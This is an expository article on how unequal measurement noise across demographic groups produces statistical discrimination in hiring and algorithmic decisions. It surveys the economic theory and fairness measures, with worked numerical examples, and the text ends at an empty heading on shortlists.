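# Unequal Measurement Noise as a Source of Unequal Algorithmic Decisions

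## What measurement noise is and how a classifier uses group information

Measurement noise is random error that makes some people's results too high and others' too low, but averages to zero over a whole group. Test scores, credit files and medical readings all contain it, and they can contain more of it for one demographic group than for another. When they do, a decision-maker who wants to predict accurately has a reason to interpret the same result differently depending on the person's group, even without ill will or a belief that one group is better. Economists have studied this since the 1970s as a form of statistical discrimination, which is unequal treatment that arises because a decision-maker with imperfect information uses group membership or group statistics to predict. The arithmetic is the same whether the decision-maker is a manager or an algorithm.

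A qualified man and a qualified woman apply for a job. Both pass the employer's test, but the employer hires the man and rejects the woman. In the version of this example in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, by the political scientists Patty and Penn (2022), the employer has no preference for men and knows that exactly half of the applicants of each sex are qualified. The difference is in the test, which sorts 80% of men correctly but only 60% of women.

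Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a hiring test, and 50 in each group are qualified. Among the men, 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants pass, so a man who passes is 80% likely to be qualified. Among the women, 30 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants pass, so a woman who passes is 60% likely to be qualified. The test passes 50 people in each group, but it makes more mistakes about women, both failing more who are qualified and passing more who aren't. If a qualified worker earns the employer 1 and an unqualified worker costs 2, then on average ten men who passed bring in 8 and lose 4, while ten women who passed bring in 6 and lose 8. The employer breaks even when an applicant is two-thirds likely to be qualified, and a woman who passes falls short of that because her pass is weaker evidence than a man's.

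### Features, priors and thresholds

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into categories, here "hire" and "reject", using recorded facts about them. Each recorded fact, such as a test score, years of schooling or a repayment history, is called a feature. A feature is also called a signal when it is treated as an imperfect measurement of some unseen quality or risk. The more noise a signal contains, the less informative it is, meaning the less it helps to predict the outcome. In test theory, psychologists measure this by the reliability of a score, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people. Reliability ranges from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfect measurement.

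The prior is what the decision-maker believes about a person before seeing the signal. In the example, it is a 50% chance of being qualified for both men and women. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction by multiplying the odds that a person is qualified by the ratio of how often qualified people produce the observed result to how often unqualified people do. Qualified men pass four times as often as unqualified men, so a pass moves the odds from even to four to one, or 80%. For women the ratio is one and a half to one, which gives 60%. If qualified and unqualified women passed equally often, a pass would leave the employer's estimate at 50%.

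The threshold is the predicted value above which the decision-maker selects a person. The employer's threshold of two-thirds follows from the gains and losses, and it is the same for both sexes. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, describes hiring the same way. An employer wants to hire everyone whose contribution to profit exceeds the wage but cannot see that contribution, so the employer predicts it from the features and hires anyone whose prediction exceeds the wage. Kasy notes that the same structure fits a bank predicting repayment, a judge predicting a defendant's behavior on bail, a university predicting grades and a clinic predicting who will develop a chronic illness.

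Which group the noise hurts depends on the hiring threshold. Among applicants who fail the test, 20% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, because failing, like passing, is weaker evidence about a woman. If bad hires cost so little that the employer would accept a 30% chance of an applicant being qualified, it would hire the women who failed but not the men.

The employer in the example follows a group-aware rule, which uses group membership when reading the signal. A group-blind rule ignores group membership. With equal numbers of men and women, 70 of the 100 people who pass are qualified. Since 70% clears the threshold, a group-blind employer hires all of them, including both applicants. The 100 hires bring in 70 and lose 60, a gain of 10, whereas hiring only the 50 men who pass would have yielded 20. A group-blind rule also does not reliably help the people whom the test measures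 less accurately. At a threshold of 75%, the group-blind employer would hire nobody, including the man, whom the test measures well. Patty and Penn explain that US employment law forbids hiring on the basis of gender, so the group-aware rule is illegal there however well it predicts.

### Other reasons why groups fare differently

Unequal noise is easy to confuse with four other sources of disparity, which call for different repairs.

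One is a difference in base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. Patty and Penn distinguish it from unequal noise using a test with three possible results: a top mark that only qualified people get, a bottom mark that only unqualified people get, and a middle mark that carries no information. An employer who sees a middle mark can rely only on the group's base rate. If 70% of women and 50% of men are qualified, an employer with a threshold of two-thirds hires the women with middle marks and rejects the men with middle marks, even though the test is equally accurate for both. If the base rates are equal but the test is more accurate for men, the employer interprets a middle mark the same way for everyone, but women get that mark more often. A more accurate test would shrink the disparity in both situations, but only in the second would it also remove a difference in how accurately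 the employer can assess the two groups.

Measurement bias is error that does not average to zero, so a signal rates a group too high or too low on average. Suppose a test places every member of one group five points below their true level. An employer who knows this can fully correct the error by adding five points back. Aigner and Cain (1977) called such a constant error "inconsequential" in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* because it does not change the test's reliability. This conclusion assumes that the employer knows the size of the error and may use group membership to correct it. Under a group-blind rule, the employer cannot make that correction, so the group remains underrated. Random error cannot be corrected this way even when group membership may be used, because nobody knows whether a given person's score is too high or too low.

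The outcome labels, the records of past outcomes from which an algorithm learns what to predict, can also be faulty. In Kasy's bail example, the outcome is further encounters with the police. If the police stop one group more often for the same conduct, the algorithm will learn to overestimate that group's risk. Cleaner features do not help with this, and checking the predictions against the same records will make them look accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that developers must define and measure the target of prediction carefully or they will entrench the biases in their data.

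The remaining source is small training samples. An algorithm with few records of a group can only roughly estimate how that group's features relate to the outcome, and if it must use one rule for everybody, the larger group mostly determines that rule. Patty and Penn quote an illustration from the computer scientists Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth. Suppose that majority students hire tutors for the SAT, the US college entrance test, take it several times and report only their best score, while minority students do none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A group-blind classifier that cannot fit both will fit the majority, because errors on the majority weigh more in the total. Tutoring and retakes also raise the majority's scores relative to ability, so the illustration contains measurement bias as well, as real cases often will. More records of minority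 students, or a separate rule for them, would help here, but unequal noise would remain even with unlimited records. In the opening example, the employer turns the woman down despite knowing exactly what a pass indicates in each group.

### Statistical discrimination, self-fulfilling beliefs and taste

The formal theory starts with *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), a three-page article by Edmund Phelps, an economist at Columbia University. The article compares an employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The hotel's food may sometimes be better, but the rule makes sense if it is hard to find out when, and if the hotel is worse at least half the time. Similarly, an employer with no distaste for Black or female workers may use race or sex in place of information that is expensive to gather. Most of the article concerns employers who think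 that Black applicants are less qualified on average, or that their abilities are more spread out. Unequal noise comes up only on the last page, as "a further case", in which white applicants' scores measure their promise with less error.

Later economists gave much more weight than Phelps had to the case in which groups have equal ability but unequally informative signals. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010), a survey of the field, presents it as one of Phelps's two basic cases and treats the other, a difference in average productivity, as theoretically uninteresting. The shift goes back largely to Aigner and Cain. Phelps had assumed that ability varies more among Black workers, which implies that test scores are more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because research had shown that the SAT predicted college grades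 less reliably for Black students than for white students. They instead assumed that test scores are less reliable for Black workers and worked out the consequences.

Aigner and Cain found that if employers pay each worker the predicted value of the work, high scorers from the noisier group earn less than white workers with the same score, low scorers earn more, and average pay is equal. A gap in average pay requires something else, such as employers who dislike risk and pay less for workers whose ability they can predict less well, or a cut-off that admits only people with high predictions. In an extreme version, Aigner and Cain imagined a test that is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, and employers who hire only people predicted to be above average. Half of the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, though the two groups are equally able.

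Aigner and Cain doubted that any of this explained most discrimination in the labour market. Pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent at the same level of schooling seemed too large to be a discount for risk. Big firms can spread such risk, the least cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large penalty ought to create demand for tests that measure the badly measured group better. These objections apply to a theory of wages under competition and have less force where an institution simply accepts or rejects people at a cut-off. Aigner and Cain thought the cut-off model suited college admissions better than jobs.

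Kenneth Arrow, writing at about the same time as Phelps, explained unequal treatment without any built-in difference between the groups. The best-known version of this explanation is Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers choose whether to invest in becoming qualified, and employers see only a noisy signal of whether they are. The signal is equally noisy for both groups. If employers believe that few members of one group are qualified, they demand a higher score from that group before assigning anyone to the better job. Investing in skill is then less likely to get its members that job, so fewer of them invest, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct. If employers had started with a better opinion of the same people, that opinion could also have proved correct. Each worker who invests also improves employers'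 opinion of the rest of the group, but isn't compensated for that benefit.

The mechanisms in the two accounts can reinforce each other. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which one group's signal is noisier and workers choose how much to invest in their skills. Because the noisier signal reflects extra skill less clearly, workers in that group earn less for acquiring it. They therefore invest less, and their average pay falls. Groups that began with equal ability end up with unequal skills, and someone who measured productivity only afterward might not suspect that the noisier signal caused the difference.

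Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in 1957, does not require imperfect information. The employer dislikes a group and gives up profit to avoid it. A perfect test of skill would give the employer in the opening example no reason to treat the woman differently. It would also break the self-fulfilling belief, because employers who can see skill directly do not need to guess it from group membership. But it would not stop an employer who dislikes women from discriminating. Since taste-based discrimination reduces profit, economists have looked for bias in the form of lost profit. Kasy objects that this standard counts accurate statistical discrimination as fair because it serves the decision-maker's interests, regardless of how it affects the people it disadvantages.

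### Three measures of fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness mostly compare how groups fare under a classifier and leave motive aside. Demographic parity requires the decision-maker to select the same share of each group, so if half of the men get the job, half of the women must get it too. The employer in the opening example violates this requirement by hiring half of the men and none of the women. A lottery would satisfy demographic parity, which is one reason few people accept parity as a sufficient test of fairness.

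Another approach is to compare error rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Equal error rates require both to match across groups, so an employer that overlooks 20% of qualified men must also overlook 20% of qualified women, and must be as likely to hire an unqualified man as an unqualified woman. The group-aware employer overlooks 20% of qualified men and all qualified women, and it hires 20% of unqualified men and no unqualified women. Patty and Penn point out that people care about different rates depending on their position. A qualified applicant wants to know the chance of getting the job, while a firm wants to know how many of its hires will be qualified.

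Corbett-Davies and Goel define calibration as the requirement that outcomes do not depend on group among people with the same risk estimate. For example, among applicants with a predicted 60% chance of being qualified, equal proportions of men and women should be qualified. A group-blind employer who gives everyone who passes a 70% chance violates calibration, because 80% of the men who pass and 60% of the women who pass are qualified.

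## Theory: equal priors, unequal noise

The hiring test in the opening example was pass/fail. Most tests give a score on a scale, and economists usually study unequal noise with a model of such a score. Phelps proposed the model, and Aigner and Cain adapted it.

Call a person's quality q. In both groups q follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The decision-maker knows this, so the prior is the same for everyone. The decision-maker cannot see q but does see a signal:

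s = q + noise

The noise also follows a normal distribution. It averages to zero, is unrelated to the person's quality, and has variance σ_g², where g is the group. Only this variance differs between the groups.

### From a score to an estimate

Someone with a high score is probably good but has probably also been lucky, so the decision-maker should discount the score. The size of the discount depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Because quality and noise are independent, the variance of the signal is the sum σ² + σ_g². The share of it that comes from quality is the reliability:

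ρ_g = σ² / (σ² + σ_g²)

The same ratio is the slope of the straight line that best predicts quality from the signal. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the signal, and the covariance is just σ², since the noise is unrelated to quality. The line passes through the group mean, which gives

estimate = μ + ρ_g(s − μ)

When all the variables are normally distributed, no curve predicts better than this line, and Bayes' rule gives the same formula. The formula is a weighted average of the person's score, with weight ρ_g, and the group mean, with weight 1 − ρ_g. Aigner and Cain note that an employer could in principle find the slope from its own records by comparing workers' test scores with their later performance.

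Noise increases the variance of the scores but reduces the variance of the estimates. It adds σ_g² to the variance of the scores, but it also makes the decision-maker give the scores less weight, and this second effect is stronger. The variance of the estimates is ρ_g² times the variance of the scores, which simplifies to ρ_gσ². As reliability falls toward zero, all the estimates in the group approach the mean.

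Suppose μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 in one group and 1 in the other. Reliability is then 0.8 and 0.5. A score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6 in the better-measured group and 1.0 in the noisier group, and a score of −2 becomes −1.6 and −1.0. The decision-maker selects everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

| | Better-measured group | Noisier group |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1 |
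| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Score needed for an estimate of 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Share selected at a threshold of 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Share selected at a threshold of −1 | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Chance of selection at a threshold of 1, quality 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Chance of selection at a threshold of 1, quality 0 | 0.006 | 0.023 |

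At a threshold of 1, the decision-maker selects only people who appear unusually good, and noisy measurement makes it harder for members of the noisier group to show that they are. The same noise makes unusually bad people harder to identify, so at a threshold of −1 fewer members of the noisier group are rejected. The advantage switches between the groups at the mean, where half of each group is selected. Above the mean, the ratio between the groups' selection rates grows as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the shares selected to about 1.3% of the better-measured group and 0.2% of the noisier group, so the better-measured group's advantage grows from less than two to one to more than five to one. Unequal noise should therefore matter most for scarce and desirable positions.

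At the high threshold, some members of the noisier group benefit from the noise. A person of quality 2, who deserves selection, is selected 93% of the time in the better-measured group but only half of the time in the noisier group. A person of quality 0, who does not deserve selection, is selected almost four times as often in the noisier group, though still rarely. At a quality of 0.5, the chance is about 7% in both groups. The extra noise therefore harms the able members of the group and helps people the decision-maker would turn down if quality were visible.

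### The objection that average pay is equal

If employers hire everyone and pay each worker the estimate, instead of making a yes-or-no decision, both groups earn the same on average. This is Aigner and Cain's result, and it holds because the average estimate in each group is μ, whatever the noise. In the running example, with pay measured relative to an average worker's, workers of quality 2 earn 1.6 on average in the better-measured group and 1.0 in the noisier one. Workers of quality −2 earn −1.6 and −1.0, so the noisier group's losses at the top and gains at the bottom cancel out.

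Aigner and Cain concluded from this that Phelps had not described economic discrimination. By their definition, a group suffers discrimination when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. Unequal pay for two equally able individuals is not enough, because an imperfect test also produces it within every group. For example, a white worker who has a bad day at the test may be paid less than an equally able white worker, which is not racial discrimination.

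That definition matters because an able worker in the noisier group is worse off than an equally able worker in the other group, and the offsetting gain goes to someone else. Equal averages will not reassure anyone who thinks equal treatment is owed to individuals. Still, the objection's arithmetic is correct, and it poses a problem for anyone trying to explain why some groups earn less on average.

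### Thresholds, risk and the matching of workers to jobs

A hiring threshold alone can create a gap in average pay. Aigner and Cain drew this idea from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike's work on test use and illustrated it with a legal minimum wage, which stops employers from hiring anyone whose estimate is too low. The threshold excludes low scorers, among whom the noisier group had done relatively well. If employers in the running example hire only people with estimates above 1, pay them their estimates, and pay everyone else nothing, average pay across all members, hired or not, is about 0.19 in the better-measured group and 0.10 in the noisier group.

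Risk aversion, by contrast, lowers pay at every score. Aigner and Cain gave the employer the utility function a − b·e^(−cq), which rises with a worker's quality q but ever more slowly. This employer values a worker at their estimated quality minus a penalty of k times the variance in quality that remains after seeing the score, where k = c/2. That variance is (1 − ρ_g)σ², which in the running example is 0.2 for the better-measured group and 0.5 for the noisier one. With k = 1, the noisier group therefore earns 0.3 less on average.

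This version also predicts that, at low enough scores, members of the noisier group earn more than others with the same score, because the line relating pay to scores is still flatter for their group. With k = 1 this happens at every score below −1. The prediction looks wrong, since Aigner and Cain knew of no data in which low-scoring Black workers earned more than white workers with the same indicators. They did find support for the flatter line in studies where an extra year of schooling raised Black men's earnings less than white men's.

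Aigner and Cain also conceded that an economist could define a worker's productivity to include how reliably a test can measure that worker. Under that definition, a worker whom employers find hard to assess is worth less to them, and lower pay is not discrimination. Aigner and Cain still called it discrimination because they thought the test was at fault.

Matching workers to jobs creates an average pay gap even when employers are indifferent to risk and hire everybody. Suppose a firm has a routine job, which yields 0 whoever does it, and a skilled job, which yields q. It gives the skilled job to everyone whose estimated q is positive, which is half of each group. Competition forces employers to pay workers what they produce in the job they get, so workers bear the cost of the firm's mistakes. Average pay is 0.36 in the better-measured group and 0.28 in the noisier one, because the firm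 more often puts members of the noisier group in the wrong job.

In the two examples with a hiring threshold or a choice of jobs, pay is flat at low estimates and then rises as the estimate increases. A group whose estimates spread more widely therefore gains more at the top than it loses at the bottom. Aigner and Cain's result of equal average pay requires pay to follow a straight line, which means a single job, no minimum and no dislike of risk, and few employers meet those conditions.

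### Beyond bell curves

In the normal model, signals can be ranked by a single number, their noise variance. Real signals can be harder to rank, because one test may be good at identifying the best people and another at identifying the worst. The statistician David Blackwell gave a general definition in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by randomly scrambling the first. The groups in the running example meet this definition, because adding independent noise with variance 0.75 to the better-measured group's scores makes them exactly as noisy as the other group's.

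Blackwell then proved that one signal is more informative than another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their choices and payoffs, does at least as well with it on average. In *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) reinterpreted this theorem as a theory of discrimination. The unknown state of the world becomes the worker's skill, the decision-maker becomes a firm that assigns workers to tasks, and the average payoff becomes the average pay of a group. If two groups have the same skills and one group's signal is less informative in Blackwell's sense, no firm pays that group more on average, and some firms pay it less. Escudé and colleagues call this systematic discrimination.

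The theorem concerns the decision-maker's payoff, not selection rates, and a group with a higher selection rate can still yield a lower payoff. At a threshold of −1, the decision-maker selects more people from the noisier group, but they exceed the threshold by less on average. The average surplus above the threshold across all members of a group, selected or not, is 1.06 for the better-measured group and 1.03 for the noisier one.

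Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked, because neither is a scrambled version of the other. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives a small example. Workers come in three types, equally common in both groups, and the firm has two jobs. In the first job, type 1 produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In the second, type 1 produces nothing, type 2 produces 0.5 and type 3 produces 3. One group takes a test that identifies type 1 but cannot separate types 2 and 3, while the other takes a test that identifies type 3 but cannot separate types 1 and 2.

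The firm makes no mistakes with the first group, because types 2 and 3 belong in the same job, and average pay is 3/2. For the second group, the firm must choose one job for a mixture of types 1 and 2. It picks the first job, where type 2 workers produce nothing, and average pay is 4/3. Chambers and Echenique conclude that discrimination can arise because the employer has different information about two groups, even if it does not have better information about either.

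Reversing the payoffs of types 1 and 3 produces a firm that favors the other group by the same margin. Some firms therefore pay one group more, and some pay the other group more. Escudé and colleagues call this pattern unsystematic discrimination and prove that it occurs exactly when neither signal is more informative than the other. A group might do well in one industry and badly in another, and a worker's prospects depend on which firms are hiring. A persistent disadvantage across all employers requires one group's signal to be more informative than the other's in Blackwell's sense, so Phelps, and Aigner and Cain, were right to focus on informativeness if they wanted to explain that kind of disadvantage.

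### Whether discrimination is avoidable

Chambers and Echenique asked which sets of possible signals rule out discrimination, so that any two groups with the same skills earn the same on average at every conceivable firm. They proved that a set does this exactly when it is "identified", meaning that a given mix of skills can arise from only one mix of signals.

Identification fails for the test in the opening example. The employer's estimates were 80% or 20% for men and 60% or 40% for women. Each pair averages to the same base rate of 50%, so the same mix of skills can arise from two different mixes of signals. Identification would hold if 80% and 20% were the only estimates an employer could ever form. But then every group with a base rate of 50% would have equal numbers of people at 80% and at 20%, so any two groups with that base rate would have the same distribution of estimates.

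Chambers and Echenique consider this condition useful to check. They also show that it holds exactly when "fair valuations" exist, which are fixed values for each skill such that every worker earns the expected value of the skills that the signal suggests. An economist could then look for discrimination by checking whether such a linear formula can explain pay. In the published version, *A Characterisation of 'Phelpsian' Statistical Discrimination* (2021), they limit the claim to discrimination that works through informative signals and the matching of workers to tasks.

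Escudé and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from it, calling discrimination "inevitable". If the condition holds, two different groups with the same skills cannot exist, so discrimination is absent only because there is nobody to discriminate against. Whenever two groups with equal skills differ at all in what employers can observe about them, some firm will pay them differently.

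Escudé and colleagues are right on the logic, and the condition offers less protection than it appears to. But by "inevitable" they mean that some possible employer would discriminate, and they don't show that any actual employer has the combination of jobs that would make it do so. Aigner and Cain's employer, for example, has one job and no threshold, and pays both groups the same on average however much the noise differs. Because hiring thresholds are so common, this limitation is perhaps not very reassuring.

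The inevitability also depends on taking the signals as given. Paula Onuchic, who co-wrote the paper, addresses this in a survey, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022). She describes a cynical reading of Phelps, in which the measurement is unfortunately uneven but the employer's response to it is efficient, so there is no point in fighting it. She replies that employers often choose how they learn about workers. In some newer models they decide how much attention to give each applicant, and in others an early bad impression stops them from finding out more. In those models the noise results from decisions that are often inefficient and could be made differently. She adds that the theory hardly explains why employers treat groups differently by race or sex rather than by some other trait.

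Escudé and colleagues extend their model to a firm deciding whom to interview. The firm at first sees only which group an applicant belongs to and must pay to learn more. Any firm that interviews the noisier group also interviews the better-measured one, but some firms interview only the better-measured group. In the running example with a threshold of 1, interviewing an applicant yields an expected surplus of about 0.059 in the better-measured group and 0.025 in the noisier group. If an interview costs 0.04, an employer who keeps the whole surplus interviews only the better-measured group. A modest difference in measurement then excludes the noisier group entirely, cutting its selection rate from 7.9% to zero, though its members are just as good and the employer's beliefs about them are accurate.

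### When the prior is wrong

These results all assume that the decision-maker knows the true distribution of quality. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that an employer who overrates a group will overpay its members and lose business to better-informed rivals. In *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption and examine how noise and mistaken beliefs combine.

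Suppose that employers in the normal model wrongly believe the average quality in both groups to be −1, when it is really 0. They pull every estimate toward this mistaken mean, with weight 1 − ρ_g, so the average estimate is −0.2 in the better-measured group and −0.5 in the noisier one. The same prejudice lowers the noisier group's average estimate two and a half times as much, because employers have less individual evidence to set against it. For the same reason, noise raises the average estimate of a group that employers overrate.

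As a result, a group with a more informative signal can earn less, though it usually earns more. Suppose that half of the workers in each of two groups are productive and the rest produce nothing. Suppose also that employers believe the productive share is 70% in the first group and 60% in the second, and that the firm has only one job. If employers can see each worker's productivity perfectly in the first group and not at all in the second, average pay is 0.5 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the group with the better reputation and the better signal earns less. Escudé and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this can happen only if employers overrate the group with the less informative signal.

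They split the effect of better information on a group's average pay into two parts. The instrumental part comes from assigning workers to more suitable tasks, and it is never negative. The perception-correcting part comes from relying less on a mistaken prior. It helps a group that employers underrate, hurts a group that they overrate, and vanishes if the prior is accurate. (Signing this second part requires that more skill means more output in every task, and that higher signals point consistently to higher skill.)

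Their worked example has skilled and unskilled workers and two tasks. A demanding task yields 1 from a skilled worker and 0 from an unskilled one, while a forgiving task yields 0.75 and 0.25. 75% of the group is skilled, but employers believe only 25% is. With no individual information, they assign everyone to the forgiving task and pay 0.375. Perfect information raises average pay by 0.25 even if nobody changes task, because employers learn how many workers are skilled. Moving the skilled workers to the demanding task adds another 0.1875. If employers instead believe 75% of the group is skilled when only 25% is, they start everyone in the demanding task and pay 0.75. Perfect information then lowers average pay to about 0.44, even though workers are better matched to tasks.

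Escudé and colleagues prove that better information about everyone narrows the pay gap between two equally skilled groups with different reputations if the new information is nearly perfect. They prove the same if employers overrate one group and underrate the other, and the improvement is too small to change anybody's task. Outside these cases, the gap can grow. They consider a firm with an ordinary task, which yields 1 with a skilled worker and 0 with an unskilled one, and a high-stakes task, which yields 4 with a skilled worker and loses 4 with an unskilled one. Half of each group is skilled, but employers believe the share is 75% in one group and 25% in the other. When the accuracy of the test given to workers rises from 69% to 80%, the gap in average pay rises from about 1.49 to 1.58. This happens because more certainty about a worker's skill adds much more value in the high-stakes task,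 which members of the favored group who test well already have, while members of the other group who test well are still in the ordinary task.

Both groups in that example get the same improved test, so it is not evidence against improving only the noisier group's signal. But it shows that giving everyone a better test doesn't reliably close gaps that come from prejudice.

### When applicants respond to the noise

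How much people prepare for a test may depend on how accurate it is. In Lundberg and Startz's model, a noisier signal discourages workers from acquiring real skills. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study preparation that improves only an applicant's score, such as exam coaching. Discouraging this kind of preparation has a benefit for the decision-maker.

Applicants in the model know their own quality and choose how much effort to put into the signal. Effort is easier for better applicants. The decision-maker sees effort plus noise and approves everyone whose signal is above some standard. Without a signal, the decision-maker would approve nobody. When the signal is precise enough, there is an equilibrium in which applicants above a certain quality make an effort and the rest make none. Those who make an effort include all the good applicants and some bad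 ones who find it worthwhile to imitate them.

More precision directly reduces both the number of applicants who get in by luck without trying and the number who try but fail by bad luck. It also makes effort more likely to succeed, so more bad applicants try. When the signal is already precise, luck hardly matters, and reducing it further gains little. But each additional bad applicant who tries goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. Past some point, more precision therefore makes the decision-maker worse off.

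The loss can be large. In Si and Zhou's illustrative example, quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and only applicants above 11 are worth approving. In the limit where noise disappears, their formula gives a cutoff of about 7.8 for making an effort, so the decision-maker approves roughly 72% of applicants when only 40% are good enough.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of quality and both have fairly precise signals, but one group's signals are noisier. The noisier group has a lower approval rate, as in the older theory. But Si and Zhou prove that a decision-maker who has a single application slot and must choose a group before seeing any signals does better by choosing the noisier group, because fewer of its bad applicants will try to pass as good. This is the opposite of the interview result, in which the employer turned the noisier group away. The results differ because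 workers in the interview model cannot influence their signals.

Si and Zhou suggest that this might help explain why institutions direct recruitment toward groups that fare badly in their selection process. They do not test this idea, and the result holds only under restrictive conditions. The decision must be yes-or-no, or similar enough to make applicants jump from little effort to a lot. The decision-maker must also be unable to commit to a standard in advance. With commitment, the decision-maker would announce a higher standard, high enough to deter all the bad applicants, and would then always gain from more precision. Competition for a fixed number of places has much the same effect, since applicants must then beat each other as well as a bar that the decision-maker is tempted to lower. Selective colleges and employers with one vacancy are closer to that situation. Finally, Si and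 Zhou prove the preference for the noisier group only for signals that are already precise. When the signal is poor, the bad applicants whom extra precision attracts are only just below the mark, and the decision-maker gains from measuring better.

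## Theory: rankings that ignore the group

Many decision-makers don't make the adjustment for noise that the normal model assumes. Some don't know that their measurements are noisier for one group. Others know but aren't allowed to use group membership, so they rank everyone by score and take the highest. Ranking by unadjusted scores reverses which group the unequal noise favors.

In the running example, suppose the decision-maker selects everyone who scores above 1.25. A score of 1.25 gives a member of the better-measured group an estimate of 1, so this cut-off selects the same 13.2% of that group as before. But it selects 18.8% of the noisier group, up from 7.9% when the decision-maker adjusted for noise. Noise spreads the noisier group's scores more widely, so more of its members score far above the mean.

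Many of them are selected by luck. A person of quality 0 has a 10.6% chance of scoring above 1.25 in the noisier group, compared with 0.6% in the better-measured one. A person of quality 2 is less likely to score above 1.25 in the noisier group, with a 77% chance compared with 93%. Ranking by raw score therefore favors the noisier group as a whole without helping its ablest members. The people selected from the noisier group have an average quality of 1.01, compared with 1.45 for the better-measured group. An employer who later compared them might wrongly conclude that the noisier group is less able.

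A cut-off below the mean favours the better-measured group instead. For example, a cut-off of −1.25 selects 86.8% of that group and 81.2% of the noisier one, because measurement error pushes more of the noisier group's scores below the cut-off.

### Why a quota can raise quality

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) show in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that a quota can improve the quality of selection when noise is unequal, contrary to the usual assumption that quotas trade quality for fairness. They use the normal model, but their decision-maker fills a fixed number of places by raw score. They call the unequal noise "implicit variance" because the decision-maker is unaware of it. They prove that raw ranking under-selects the better-measured group whenever fewer than half of the candidates get places, and the noisier group whenever more than half do. They also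 prove that demographic parity raises the average quality of those selected, except when exactly half of the candidates get places, in which case it changes nothing.

The proof rests on comparing the last people admitted from each group. At a common cut-off of 1.25, the last person admitted from the better-measured group has an estimated quality of 1.0, and the last from the noisier group has 0.625. Moving one place from the noisier group to the better-measured one therefore gains about 0.375. Each further move gains less, because the decision-maker has to go further down one group's list and turn away higher scorers on the other's. Write x for the share of the noisier group selected, p for that group's share of all candidates, and α for the share of all candidates selected. The average quality U of the people selected then changes with x at the rate

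U′(x) = (p/α) × (e_noisy − e_measured)

where each e is the estimated quality of the last person admitted from that group. As x rises, e_noisy falls and e_measured rises, so U has a single peak. The peak is the group-aware selection, which takes less than α of the noisier group when places are scarce. Raw ranking takes more than α. Parity takes exactly α, so it lies between raw ranking and the peak, and a move from raw ranking to parity goes uphill.

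The same argument covers milder quotas. A γ-rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least γ times the other's. Setting γ to 1 gives demographic parity, and 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in their 1978 employee selection guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, apparently these ones. To satisfy a γ-rule, the decision-maker fills a guaranteed number of places from the top of each group's own list and the rest from the combined list. With γ below 1, the rule never does worse than raw ranking but gains less than parity does.

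The table shows four rules applied to the running example. The groups are equal in size, and each rule selects 16% of all candidates, the share who score above 1.25.

| Rule | Selected from better-measured group | Selected from noisier group | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off on the raw score | 13.2% | 18.8% | 1.19 |
| Four-fifths rule | 14.2% | 17.8% | 1.20 |
| Demographic parity | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.22 |
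| Same cut-off on the noise-adjusted estimate | 18.8% | 13.2% | 1.23 |

Parity works here as a rough correction for noise. It puts the noisier group's cut-off 1.26 times as far above the mean as the other group's, while the best rule puts it 1.6 times as far. The decision-maker must know how noisy each group's scores are to apply the best rule, but only has to rank each group separately to apply parity. Ranking the groups separately still uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

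Parity adds only about 2% to average quality in the table because the noise differs only moderately between the two groups. Emelianov and colleagues mostly illustrate their results with a much larger difference, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. Quality has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the noisier group makes up 40% of candidates. If the decision-maker selects the top 10%, the paper's formulas imply that raw ranking selects about 23% of the noisier group and 1% of the other. The average quality of those selected is 1.57 under raw ranking and 2.25 under parity. Raw ranking puts so many lucky people at the top that average quality rises when the decision-maker selects 30% of candidates instead of 10%.

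An improvement from 1.57 to 2.25 is a gain of over 40%, but that percentage depends on where the quality scale starts. If average quality were 10 instead of 1, the same 0.68-point improvement would be a gain of less than 7%. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

### Shortlists

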